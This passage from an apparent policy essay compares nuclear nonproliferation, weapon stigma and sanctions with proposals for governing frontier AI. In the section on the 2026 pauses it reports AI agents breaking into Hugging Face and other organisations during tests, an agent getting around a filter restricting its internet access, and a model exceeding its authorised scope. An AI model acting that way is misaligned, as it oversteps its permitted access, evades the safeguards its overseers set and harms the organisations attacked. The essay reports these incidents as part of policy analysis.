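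In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave respondents a harsher choice, modelled on President Truman's in 1945. In their scenario, Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American service members. The United States can invade, probably losing 20,000 more, or try to end the war by bombing an Iranian city. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, 55.6 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. Raising the toll twentyfold, to 2 million, reduced that share by about eight percentage points, to 47.7 percent. Some people who preferred the invasion would still have backed a president who chose the strike. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that his most shocking finding was that 60 percent would approve of killing the 2 million.

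In another version, respondents could also choose a peace deal that left Iran's supreme leader as a spiritual figure without political power. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that 41.1 percent chose the deal and 40.3 percent chose the nuclear strike, even though the strike was no longer needed to save American soldiers. Preble takes this as a sign of a desire for revenge.

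*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 repeat of the Iran scenario with 2,957 American adults, randomly assigned to 14 versions. Most versions gave the number of soldiers who would die if the ground war continued, from 100 to 40,000. Support for a nuclear strike rose with that number, but was significant even at 100. Respondents later saw both strikes side by side, and some who had been appalled at killing 100,000 civilians came to accept it as a lesser evil than killing 2 million. The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole country. The effect of changing the numbers is more reliable because of the random assignment.

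Other researchers doubt that such surveys can measure a taboo. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and have no real political stakes, so they based their own experiment on Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons in the 2016 campaign. *Nuclear Shibboleths* describes the survey evidence as impressive but contested, and the theory behind it as problematic.

The experiment's design also poses a difficulty, because the article that respondents read tells them that American leaders are already considering a nuclear strike. If the taboo works by keeping people from considering a strike at all, the experiment removes it before asking the question. Members of the public also do not order nuclear strikes. Still, the surveys show that public revulsion could not be relied on to stop a president who wanted to use the bomb. That is a serious problem for the claim that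 Americans at large have absorbed the taboo.

Foreign opinion may not be a strong restraint either, since stigma depends on people being willing to condemn friendly countries. In experiments in the United States and India described in Lawfare, support for a nuclear strike was no lower when an allied or partner country carried it out than when the respondent's own government did. Between 37 and 54 percent were in favour, though none of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons.

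None of these experiments asked how people would regard a country that acquired the bomb, though the finding on precedent comes closest. People who oppose using a weapon because others might copy them have a selfish reason to support a shared rule, even without moral revulsion, provided they believe others will follow it too.

### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States blamed Bashar al-Assad's government and prepared to bomb Syria. Within weeks, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which international teams removed by the following summer.

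Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons under threat of attack, so stigma alone did not disarm it. But stigma helps explain the threat. Assad's forces had by then killed far more people with bullets and bombs, and no Western government had been about to intervene over those deaths, but the taboo against chemical weapons turned their use into an international crisis.

Stigma did not make Assad stop using chemical weapons. Government aircraft dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the attack on Douma followed a year later. Syria denied all of it, much as Iraq had done for most of its war with Iran. The denials are some evidence that the norm still mattered, because Syria would not have needed to lie about using a weapon that others accepted. Denial was also easy, because Russia defended Syria and blocked the renewal of a UN investigation. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons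 Convention suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Other governments were divided, and Assad cared more about surviving the war than about the opinion of those that already wanted him gone.

After Assad fell from power in December 2024, Syria's new government invited the inspectors in. It wanted recognition and an end to sanctions, so the stigma that had barely affected Assad gave his successors a reason to cooperate.

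### Bans that the possessors never signed

Campaigners wrote the Mine Ban Treaty (1997), the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) with no exemption for states that possess the weapons. They hoped to stigmatise the weapons even among states that refused to join.

The mine treaty has the best record. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined, but open trade in antipersonnel mines has almost disappeared. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992 and has hardly used them since the Gulf War of 1991. Stigma is a plausible cause of this restraint, because no law obliged the United States to follow a treaty it had rejected. However, the export ban came five years before the treaty, and a military with aircraft and precision weapons gives up little by doing without cheap mines. Stigma also has not stopped Russia from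 laying huge numbers of mines in Ukraine.

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many don't explode on landing but can explode later when civilians pick them up. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and a political climate that made it hard to get exports approved. Human rights groups had campaigned against Saudi Arabia's use of the weapons in Yemen, and the White House had blocked a shipment to the Saudis that spring. Reputation seems to have worked through the government's licensing decisions and the company's sales, so it can't usefully be separated from law as a cause.

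War has since weakened both norms. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved antipersonnel mines a year later. Several allies that had banned cluster munitions objected but did not punish the United States. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, have left the mine treaty, and Lithuania has also left the cluster convention. They gave formal notice instead of cheating, which suggests they still cared about their reputation for keeping promises even when they no longer accepted the stigma on these weapons.

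A UN conference adopted the nuclear ban treaty by 122 votes to 1. The treaty took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 parties, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined, and no arsenal has shrunk because of it. Some investors have responded, including the Dutch civil servants' pension fund, which announced in 2018 that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. Such divestment is a trivial cost to a state that believes the bomb guarantees its survival.

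The nuclear stigma might be stronger if the NPT had exempted nobody. Price and Tannenwald describe how Arab governments used the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" against the West, asking why they should renounce chemical weapons while Israel and the great powers kept nuclear ones. India similarly complained of nuclear apartheid. Both arguments work because the exemption shows that respectable states are allowed to have nuclear weapons.

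Even with the exemption, a state can be disgraced for breaking its promise rather than for having the weapon. Iran is in trouble because it accepted safeguards and then fell short of them, whereas India had promised nothing and eventually got a trade waiver. A partial regime can therefore stigmatise cheats fairly well, but it has much more difficulty stigmatising states that stay outside it, which for AI might include some of the most capable ones.

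### The same conditions for AI

These cases suggest that stigma restrains an actor only if outsiders can recognise the act, the audiences that matter agree it is wrong, the actor cares what they think, and the act does not bring more prestige than disgrace. The table gives rough judgements for four acts that people have tried, or might try, to stigmatise.

| Act | Can outsiders recognise it? | Do audiences agree it is wrong? | Does it bring prestige? |
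|---|---|---|---|
| An attack by a weapon that picks its own targets | Rarely, since a remotely piloted drone leaves the same wreckage | Many governments do, several major military powers do not | Some, among armed forces |
| Training a model above a compute threshold | Only with monitoring | No | A lot |
| Letting AI agents break into other companies' systems | Usually, once the victim reports it | Mostly | None |
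| Building superintelligence | There is no agreed test | Much of the public does, leading governments do not | A great deal |

Whether an actor cares about stigma depends on who it is. Companies have more to lose than armies or intelligence agencies because they need customers, investors and scarce engineers. *Organizational Stigma* (Hudson, Patterson and Dong, 2025) reviews years of research on this outside AI. But if a company sells mainly to its own government, that customer may welcome what others condemn.

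The acts that score best in the table are failures of control, such as an AI agent attacking a stranger's computers, which nobody boasts about. But companies proudly announce that they have trained very large models, the act that most compute-based proposals would restrict.

### Campaigns, letters and grades

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, started in 2013 and modelled itself on the campaign to ban landmines. It wants a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further talks on such weapons, with Russia voting against. There is still no treaty, and both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones that can guide themselves to a target once jamming cuts off the operator.

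Reputational pressure had a clearer effect on Google. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, under which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. No law required this, and Google gave up revenue, so concern for its reputation among its own staff is the best explanation. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

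In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute released at about the same time, 64 percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. Only 5 percent favoured fast, unregulated development.

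No leading developer stopped. The polling figures may also overstate how firmly people hold these views. In the nuclear surveys, aversion weakened once respondents had to weigh it against American lives, and a fair test for AI would be to ask people whether they would still want a halt if China carried on. Campaigners had tried to make "super intelligence" a warning, but within a year the American government had adopted it as its own name for the technology it wants to lead in.

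The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match the commitment. The similar titles suggest that the letter may have influenced how executives talk. Altman's quick reply looks more like evidence of reputational pressure, since no law required him to match a rival's promise and refusing would have looked bad. But both companies had by then disclosed serious security incidents, which gave them other reasons to want outside help. Making a promise is also much easier than admitting the evaluators and acting on what they find.

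The Future of Life Institute also grades companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control. Like the corruption index, the AI Safety Index labels those it rates, but the label matters only if customers, investors or recruits act on it.

Changes that the grades clearly caused are hard to find. Elon Musk's company xAI received poor grades in the July 2025 edition and published a risk management framework the next month. The grades may have prompted this, but xAI had also promised such a framework at a summit in 2024 and had just signed the safety chapter of a European Union code of practice. Isolating the effect of the grades would require comparing graded and ungraded companies under the same legal duties.

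A better example is OpenAI's treatment of former staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving the company had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing their shares. Altman said he was embarrassed, and within about a week OpenAI had begun releasing them from the promise. No court or regulator had ordered it to, and nothing about the company's security or costs had changed that week. The policy had become public, hardly anyone defended it, and it was easy to reverse. Few decisions about training frontier models have all three features.

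### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI later paused one type of training for its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. In September another agent got around a filter meant to restrict its internet access during training, and OpenAI paused training and most other work with its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Anthropic suspended external hacking evaluations and its riskier training for several weeks after some of its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

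The companies took these costly steps in public view, and concern for their reputations might explain them. The obvious alternative explanation is security. A developer that cannot keep its agents inside a test has good reason to stop until it can, even if nobody else ever finds out. Lawyers would probably also advise stopping, because breaking into computers is illegal and federal officials and a Senate committee were asking questions.

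The timing of a pause is some evidence of its motive. Security is the more likely motive if a company stops work when it discovers a problem, while stopping only after publicity suggests concern for reputation. In September OpenAI stopped the affected training run because of the incident. According to AP, the much wider pause came within hours of OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had also probed US government websites. That timing fits a concern for reputation, but the company may simply have needed a few days to understand what had happened.

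The shelved release appears to have been motivated more by security than by reputation. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that mainly wanted credit for caution would have had reason to announce the decision itself. Avoiding another scandal may also have been a motive, since a model that exceeds its instructions is likely to embarrass its maker eventually.

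There is also little sign that the scandals hurt OpenAI much. On 29 September, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking new investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Investors may care more about the models' capabilities than about what happened to Hugging Face. Anthropic's conduct also suggests that reputational pressure is weak. In February it withdrew a well-known promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Embarrassment is supposed to make a public promise hard to abandon, but competition evidently mattered more.

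The pauses therefore show that frontier developers can stop expensive work at short notice, but they are weak evidence that outsiders can shame developers into stopping. Better evidence would be a company that halted profitable work it considered safe and legal because customers or staff objected, and Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is the nearest case.

### Does the pressure fall on the wrong actors?

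Companies that disclose their failures expose themselves to criticism that quieter companies may escape. If OpenAI and Anthropic conclude that disclosure brought them only bad headlines and investigations, they will publish less next time.

This drawback of relying on reputation can be reduced. Graders can give lower marks to companies that stay silent, as the Safety Index does by giving credit for transparency. Victims can also disclose incidents. Hugging Face first made the July attack public, before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely source. Governments can also make disclosure compulsory. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, which gives careful companies less reason to fear that they alone will look bad.

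Another objection is that governments treat leadership in AI as a matter of national pride, so foreign condemnation may only confirm that they are winning. Many Indians celebrated their country's nuclear tests in 1998, even though the tests brought foreign sanctions. But an activity can lose its prestige. France resumed nuclear testing in the Pacific in 1995, expecting to show its independence, but consumers boycotted French wine and governments in the region protested. France stopped in January 1996 after six of the eight tests it had planned, though it said it had the data it needed, and it signed the test ban treaty that September. Everyone knew when France had tested a bomb, which gave the protesters an advantage that critics of AI lack.

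Condemnation can also drive work into secrecy. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme while publicly supporting the ban. Similarly, a company that fears criticism for releasing a powerful model could keep it for internal use, where outsiders see much less. In the earlier worked example, greater disgrace deterred the government only because it still had a fair chance of being exposed. Public criticism therefore has to come with ways to learn what is done in secret, such as protection for employees who report hidden projects. Lighter penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly, and heavier ones for those it conceals, would also make secrecy less attractive.

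## What happens when a violation is found

Catching a cheat is useful only if somebody can still do something about it. Nonproliferation specialists call this requirement timely warning. The breakout time, which is how long a state needs to get from its permitted position to the prohibited capability, has to be longer than the time other governments need to react:

detection + decision + response < breakout time

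### Iran's breakout time

In Iran's case, breakout time usually means the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The Arms Control Association (2024) estimates that before the talks on the 2015 nuclear deal, this time was two to three months; under the deal, it was about 12 months; and by early 2024, almost six years after the United States left the deal, it was about a week. According to the association's *Appendix D*, the deal limited Iran to 5,060 centrifuges of an old type for enrichment and 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. As in the earlier centrifuge example, about 5,000 such machines need a year to produce one significant quantity.

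Suppose inspectors need 30 days to notice a rush to build a nuclear bomb, governments need 60 days to agree on a response, and the response takes another 90 days to have an effect. That adds up to 180 days.

| Period | Breakout time | Margin after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 60–90 days | 90–120 days too late |
| Under the deal | 365 days | 185 days to spare |
| Early 2024 | 7 days | 173 days too late |

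Iran International's *US Officials* reports that Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, also thought six months would be enough time to respond to an open breakout, by force if necessary. The estimates leave out the time needed to turn the uranium into a usable weapon. In principle this gives other governments longer to respond, but by then the uranium could be in a small workshop that nobody can find.

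### A training run discovered on day 60

Suppose a developer secretly starts a 90-day training run on 32,000 chips, and inspectors discover it on day 60. If inspectors take ten days to confirm the finding and governments take ten more to agree on a response, ten days remain to cut off the power. Sanctions that take months to have an effect would come too late to stop the run.

Even an immediate shutdown would leave the developer with two-thirds of the training done. Developers save copies of the weights as they go, so this one could move the latest copy to another site and finish there. On 8,000 chips, the remaining third would take

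32,000 × 30 / 8,000 = 120 days

Whoever stops the run therefore also has to secure the saved copies.

Once training is complete, the developer can copy the weights elsewhere, so destroying the data centre would no longer destroy the model. Other governments could still deny the developer the chips to run it at scale, and could patch software that the model might attack. Daley writes that detection at this stage provides "information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that the parties have agreed in advance.

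Governments would have more time to respond if the rules prohibited an earlier step. A cluster of 32,000 chips takes months to assemble, so a ban on undeclared clusters would let inspectors act before training began. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier AI development, similarly suggests drawing the line at advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power. No international body could debate a response in minutes, and Brundage warns in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or minutes, though others could take months.

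### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The mildest formal response to a nuclear violation is for the IAEA's board to declare the state in non-compliance. The board can then refer the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions that every country must apply.

This process is slow. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Council in February 2006, and the Council first imposed sanctions that December. In the current dispute, the board made its finding in June 2025 and its referral 15 months later, in September 2026, although Iran's breakout time before the first attacks had been about a week.

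North Korea used the delay to build a bomb. It expelled inspectors in December 2002 and announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea had given notice in 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect, so it claimed that only one day remained. The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council in February, but China, North Korea's main trading partner, opposed sanctions. The Council imposed none over the nuclear programme until October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb.

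Sanctions since then have not reversed the programme. *From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) finds that American policy had limited success when it also offered economic and political incentives.

A state that leaves the NPT can also try to keep the technology it acquired as a member. An AI agreement could avoid this by supplying chips on the condition that a member that leaves must return them or let inspectors disable them. The notice period would have to be longer than a training run, or a member could start a run after giving notice and finish it before its obligations ended.

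### Why successful sanctions are hard to count

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that since the late 1970s, American sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have failed to stop existing ones. It argues that deterrence is their main effect, so sanctions look ineffective if one counts only the states that were sanctioned.

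The change came when Congress made the threat credible with laws in 1976 and 1977 that required the government to cut off economic and military aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology under certain conditions. According to Nicholas Miller of Brown University, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so between 1980 and his study. If those figures mean eleven and two, the rate fell from about one new programme every two years to one every 17. Miller also found that the more a country depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain.

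An invented example shows how the bias arises. Twenty states consider building a bomb. Fifteen depend on American trade and aid, so they drop the idea when the United States threatens sanctions. The other five go ahead, the United States sanctions them, and one gives up.

Success among sanctioned states: 1 / 5 = 20 percent

Success among all states threatened: 16 / 20 = 80 percent

The second figure can also mislead, because some of the fifteen might have abstained anyway. If ten of them would have, the threat changed the behaviour of 6 states out of 10.

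The fall in new programmes does not by itself establish Miller's case, because suppliers tightened export controls and more states joined the NPT in the same years. His finding about dependence is better evidence, since those changes also affected many countries that had little to lose from American sanctions. But dependent countries were often American allies, so it is hard to separate their fear of losing trade from their fear of losing protection.

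A threat also works only if the target can avoid the penalty by complying. Miller (2019) recommends making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, even if that sometimes means lifting those imposed over other disputes. Otherwise a government that gives up its programme may still face penalties for having had one.

### South Korea's reprocessing plant

South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after President Nixon withdrew some American troops, and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States delayed financing for a South Korean power reactor and warned that the purchase would endanger the whole relationship, including military protection. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

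The threat worked because South Korea faced a hostile neighbour and relied on American forces. But carrying it out would have given South Korea a stronger reason to want the bomb, because it would have lost American protection. Similar pressure made Taiwan give up its reprocessing work in the 1970s, but Taiwan continued research in secret. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States, which then made Taiwan close the reactor that could have supplied its plutonium.

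### Sabotage and bombing

Governments have also attacked nuclear programmes directly. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009 and 2010. Iran kept enriching uranium, and by MIRI's figure the worm probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. The raid removed one route to plutonium, but *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that it also led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons programme. Iraq had to turn to uranium enrichment, which was slower and harder, but by 1991 it was close to being able to build a bomb. This account suggests that a successful raid can make the next programme harder to find. It does not prove that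 Iraq would have abstained without the raid, since Saddam already wanted nuclear weapons.

The attacks on Iran have been much larger. Israel and the United States bombed its main nuclear sites in June 2025, and the sites came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any damaged facility since June 2025, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports. This is good evidence that the attacks stopped work at the plants they hit.

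It is much weaker evidence about the programme as a whole, because inspectors have no access to those plants or to Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium. Enriching to 60 percent is about 99 percent of the work of making weapons-grade uranium, so if the stock survived, Iran could finish the job in a small hidden plant. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that satellite images have shown vehicles moving near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored such uranium. The images cannot show what the vehicles carried.

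The attacks therefore probably lengthened Iran's breakout time but made a breakout harder to detect. Iran's parliament responded to the 2025 strikes with a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In November 2026 the deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war had ended permanently. He suggested that the inspection request was probably a way to assess how well American weapons had worked.

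Better inspections might not have prevented the war. Brundage points out that almost nobody disputed the IAEA's main findings about Iran before the bombing. The United States and Israel disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, a question inspectors could not settle by measuring uranium.

### Cutting off chips and customers

An AI regime would probably begin with penalties on trade. Refusing to sell new chips is an obvious one, but the violator keeps the chips it already has. If a developer normally quadruples its computing power every year, losing 90 days of deliveries leaves it with

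4^(−90/365) ≈ 71 percent

of what it would otherwise have had. That would barely affect a training run already under way. After a year without deliveries, the figure would be 25 percent. A cloud provider can close an account within hours, so a violator that rents its chips is much easier to stop.

Miller's findings suggest that the threat would work best on countries that depend on American chips and have not yet begun a forbidden project, such as Malaysia. It would work less well on China, which is building its own chip industry and already does without many of the best chips, so the United States has little left to withhold.

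Companies could also lose customers. Daley proposes that the parties suspend access to each other's markets, and the European Commission can already require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose AI model from the European market. A ban on sales would hurt a company that needs revenue to pay for its data centres, but it would do little against a military project or a company that expected to recover the loss once its model was finished.

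### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a much harsher arrangement, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that if one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and finally with strikes on data centres. Fear of this should deter every state from trying.

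In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney restates the argument as three premises, assuming the United States leads in AI. He estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance that all three premises hold is then about 25 percent. These numbers are one researcher's guesses, and critics have disputed all three premises.

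China would first have to believe that falling behind would be disastrous. Hendrycks and colleagues think it would, because AI that does its own research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to be gradual and uneven, with no single moment at which one country gains control. Delaney adds that even superintelligence might struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon. China's beliefs matter more here than whether they are correct, and Mazarr says most reports on Chinese officials suggest that they do not currently think a decisive moment is approaching.

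Next, China would have to recognise the danger in time. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that senior American officials said DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025. A government that watched only chips and data centres could miss a better algorithm, or attack a new cloud service that it mistook for a bid for dominance. MIRI adds that developers automate research a little at a time, so no step clearly crosses a line.

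Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. No country has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke nuclear retaliation. They also think fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. A state can deter an act with a vague threat, but it still has to find out that the act has taken place. The comparison with the grid is therefore only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout.

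China would also need to be able to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, and that most laboratories have poor security. MIRI expects sabotage only to slow development, since engineers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without using nuclear weapons.

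Even effective sabotage might not persuade the United States to stop. Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a government that halts its project loses much the same thing as one whose project a rival destroys. Suppose success is worth 10, the project costs 2, and *s* is the chance that sabotage prevents success. Racing pays if

10(1 − *s*) − 2 > 0, that is, if *s* < 0.8

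If success is worth 100, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 98 percent of the time. The belief that superintelligence would be decisive therefore gives China a reason to attack and the United States a reason to keep racing. China could threaten further punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, but MIRI warns that this carries a much higher risk of war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if it fails to stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. This is reasonable, but it means the threat could slow a race, which is less than they originally claimed.

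The proposal also conflicts with efforts to prevent the theft of weights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to spy on a project and sabotage it. If developers blocked cyberattacks too, missiles would be the only threat left. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls that situation dangerously unstable, although it prefers deterrence to a race. Mazarr proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI and that they make their data centres harder to destroy. Hendrycks and Khoja consider some hardening of that kind a drastic escalation.

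Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but that precedent is not encouraging. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, yet its attackers ended up knowing less about its uranium than before. China could retaliate, and after an attack on its data centres it could continue with any weights it had already copied.

### Possessors and their protectors

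The five states that are allowed to have nuclear weapons under the NPT are also the permanent members of the Security Council, so each can veto sanctions on itself or its friends. They include the United States and China, the two leading AI powers.

In an agreement between two rivals, each can punish the other by ending its own restraint. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the threat of American withdrawal did not bring Russia back into compliance. The United States left the treaty in 2019. The same threat would be even weaker in an AI agreement if the violator expected to win the race that followed.

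The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could hurt either AI power by withholding chipmaking machines, memory or finished chips. But the first three have defence treaties with the United States and Taiwan relies on American support, so they are unlikely to act together against Washington. A company that broke the rules might also have its own government's protection. Outsiders could refuse to buy its products, but they would need that government's permission to inspect its data centres.

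The state that normally enforces the rules can also protect a violator. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme, then resumed it in 1981 because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. In 2024 Russia, which had begun buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Such exceptions may affect other states' behaviour, since Kaplow (2014) found in data on nuclear violations that a regime's track record influences later compliance.

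Governments can act outside the Council, as the United States and its allies often have with sanctions. They can also decide on penalties before anyone knows who will need protecting from them. The 2015 Iran deal did this with a procedure called snapback. Once a party complained of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore block continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month.

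An AI agreement could work the same way if chip export licences expired every six months unless inspectors certified the buyer. A state protecting the buyer would then need to win support for continuing the supply, instead of just blocking a decision to stop it. But this would still depend on exporters honouring the result, and Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions on Iran.

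## Complete designs for AI compared

A rule about who may have advanced AI needs inspectors, cooperation from suppliers, and penalties, and a weakness in one of these can undermine the others. Four proposals are complete enough to compare as whole designs.

Belfield pairs his Secure Chips Agreement with an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. Like the IAEA, the agency would promote the technology and check that countries use it safely. It would grow out of cooperation among national AI safety institutes, which test models for their governments. Data-centre inspections would come in the last of five phases. Belfield expects the members to be American allies, probably without China. But China could in principle regain access to chips by meeting the agency's standards, an option that current American controls do not offer.

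Emery-Xu and colleagues propose NPT+, a small club with norms of use. The proposal is an outline rather than a treaty text, and it would leave enforcement to states.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the most detailed design, a draft treaty from MIRI with fifteen articles. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP in every member state, including the United States and China. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

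The simplest design is an exchange of warnings, which Scher and colleagues describe as a step towards their treaty. The United States and China would tell each other before starting large training runs or releasing powerful models, but neither would have to cancel them. Once a year, each would also confidentially describe its most consequential systems and the data centres behind them.

| | Belfield | NPT+ | MIRI draft | Exchange of warnings |
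|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Member states, probably without China | States outside the club, and club members in how they use AI | All members, including the United States and China | The United States and China |
| What is restricted? | Large training runs without outside assessment, and chip sales to uncertified states | Acquiring the most advanced AI, and some uses of it | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, research into better methods, unmonitored chip clusters | Nothing, but large runs and releases require notice |
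| Who inspects? | National institutes, later the international agency | The states that enforce the regime | An international technical body, and the two powers separately | Nobody, apart from intelligence agencies |
| Who supplies? | Chip-producing members, to certified states | The club, by sharing benefits | Members, to one another | No supply arrangement |
| What does a violation trigger? | Loss of chip imports until the state complies | Whatever penalties the enforcing states choose | Extra monitoring, sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks | Nothing fixed |
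| What do possessors give up? | Freedom to train and release models without assessment | Some uses, and a share of the benefits | New frontier models, possibly for decades | Secrecy about their plans |

### Equal limits and unequal votes

The MIRI draft applies the same training limits to everyone, but it gives most members no vote. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would decide on inspections, thresholds and amendments, and both would have to agree. Their amendments would bind all the other members, whereas an amendment to the NPT binds only the states that ratify it.

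In return, members could buy AI chips and keep running existing models in monitored data centres, while non-members would be refused chips. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The NPT does not require countries that withdraw to hand over or disable equipment. A country with a large chip industry might refuse to join on those terms.

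The main argument for NPT+ is its precedent in the nuclear regime. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare it with intrusive monitoring of every country's AI development, a single international organisation that controls the leading systems, and domination by whoever gets far enough ahead. Despite the precedent, they think it is too early to tell whether nonproliferation, monitoring or an international monopoly is most feasible.

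Scher and colleagues cite their own precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and START I required the two superpowers to retire thousands of warheads each. Great powers have accepted numerical limits below what they already had. But they kept large fleets and arsenals, and START I largely let them modernise what remained. The MIRI draft would let countries keep their existing models but not build better ones, which is a much bigger concession if they expect the next model to matter more than all the previous ones.

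Precedent is also a limited guide to success because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, it shows that governments can agree to a measure, not that the measure will work for AI. The case for NPT+ rests mostly on a single regime whose effect is hard to measure.

### A possessor's laboratory hides a training run

Suppose an American company secretly starts a 90-day training run that is large enough to fall under every design's rules.

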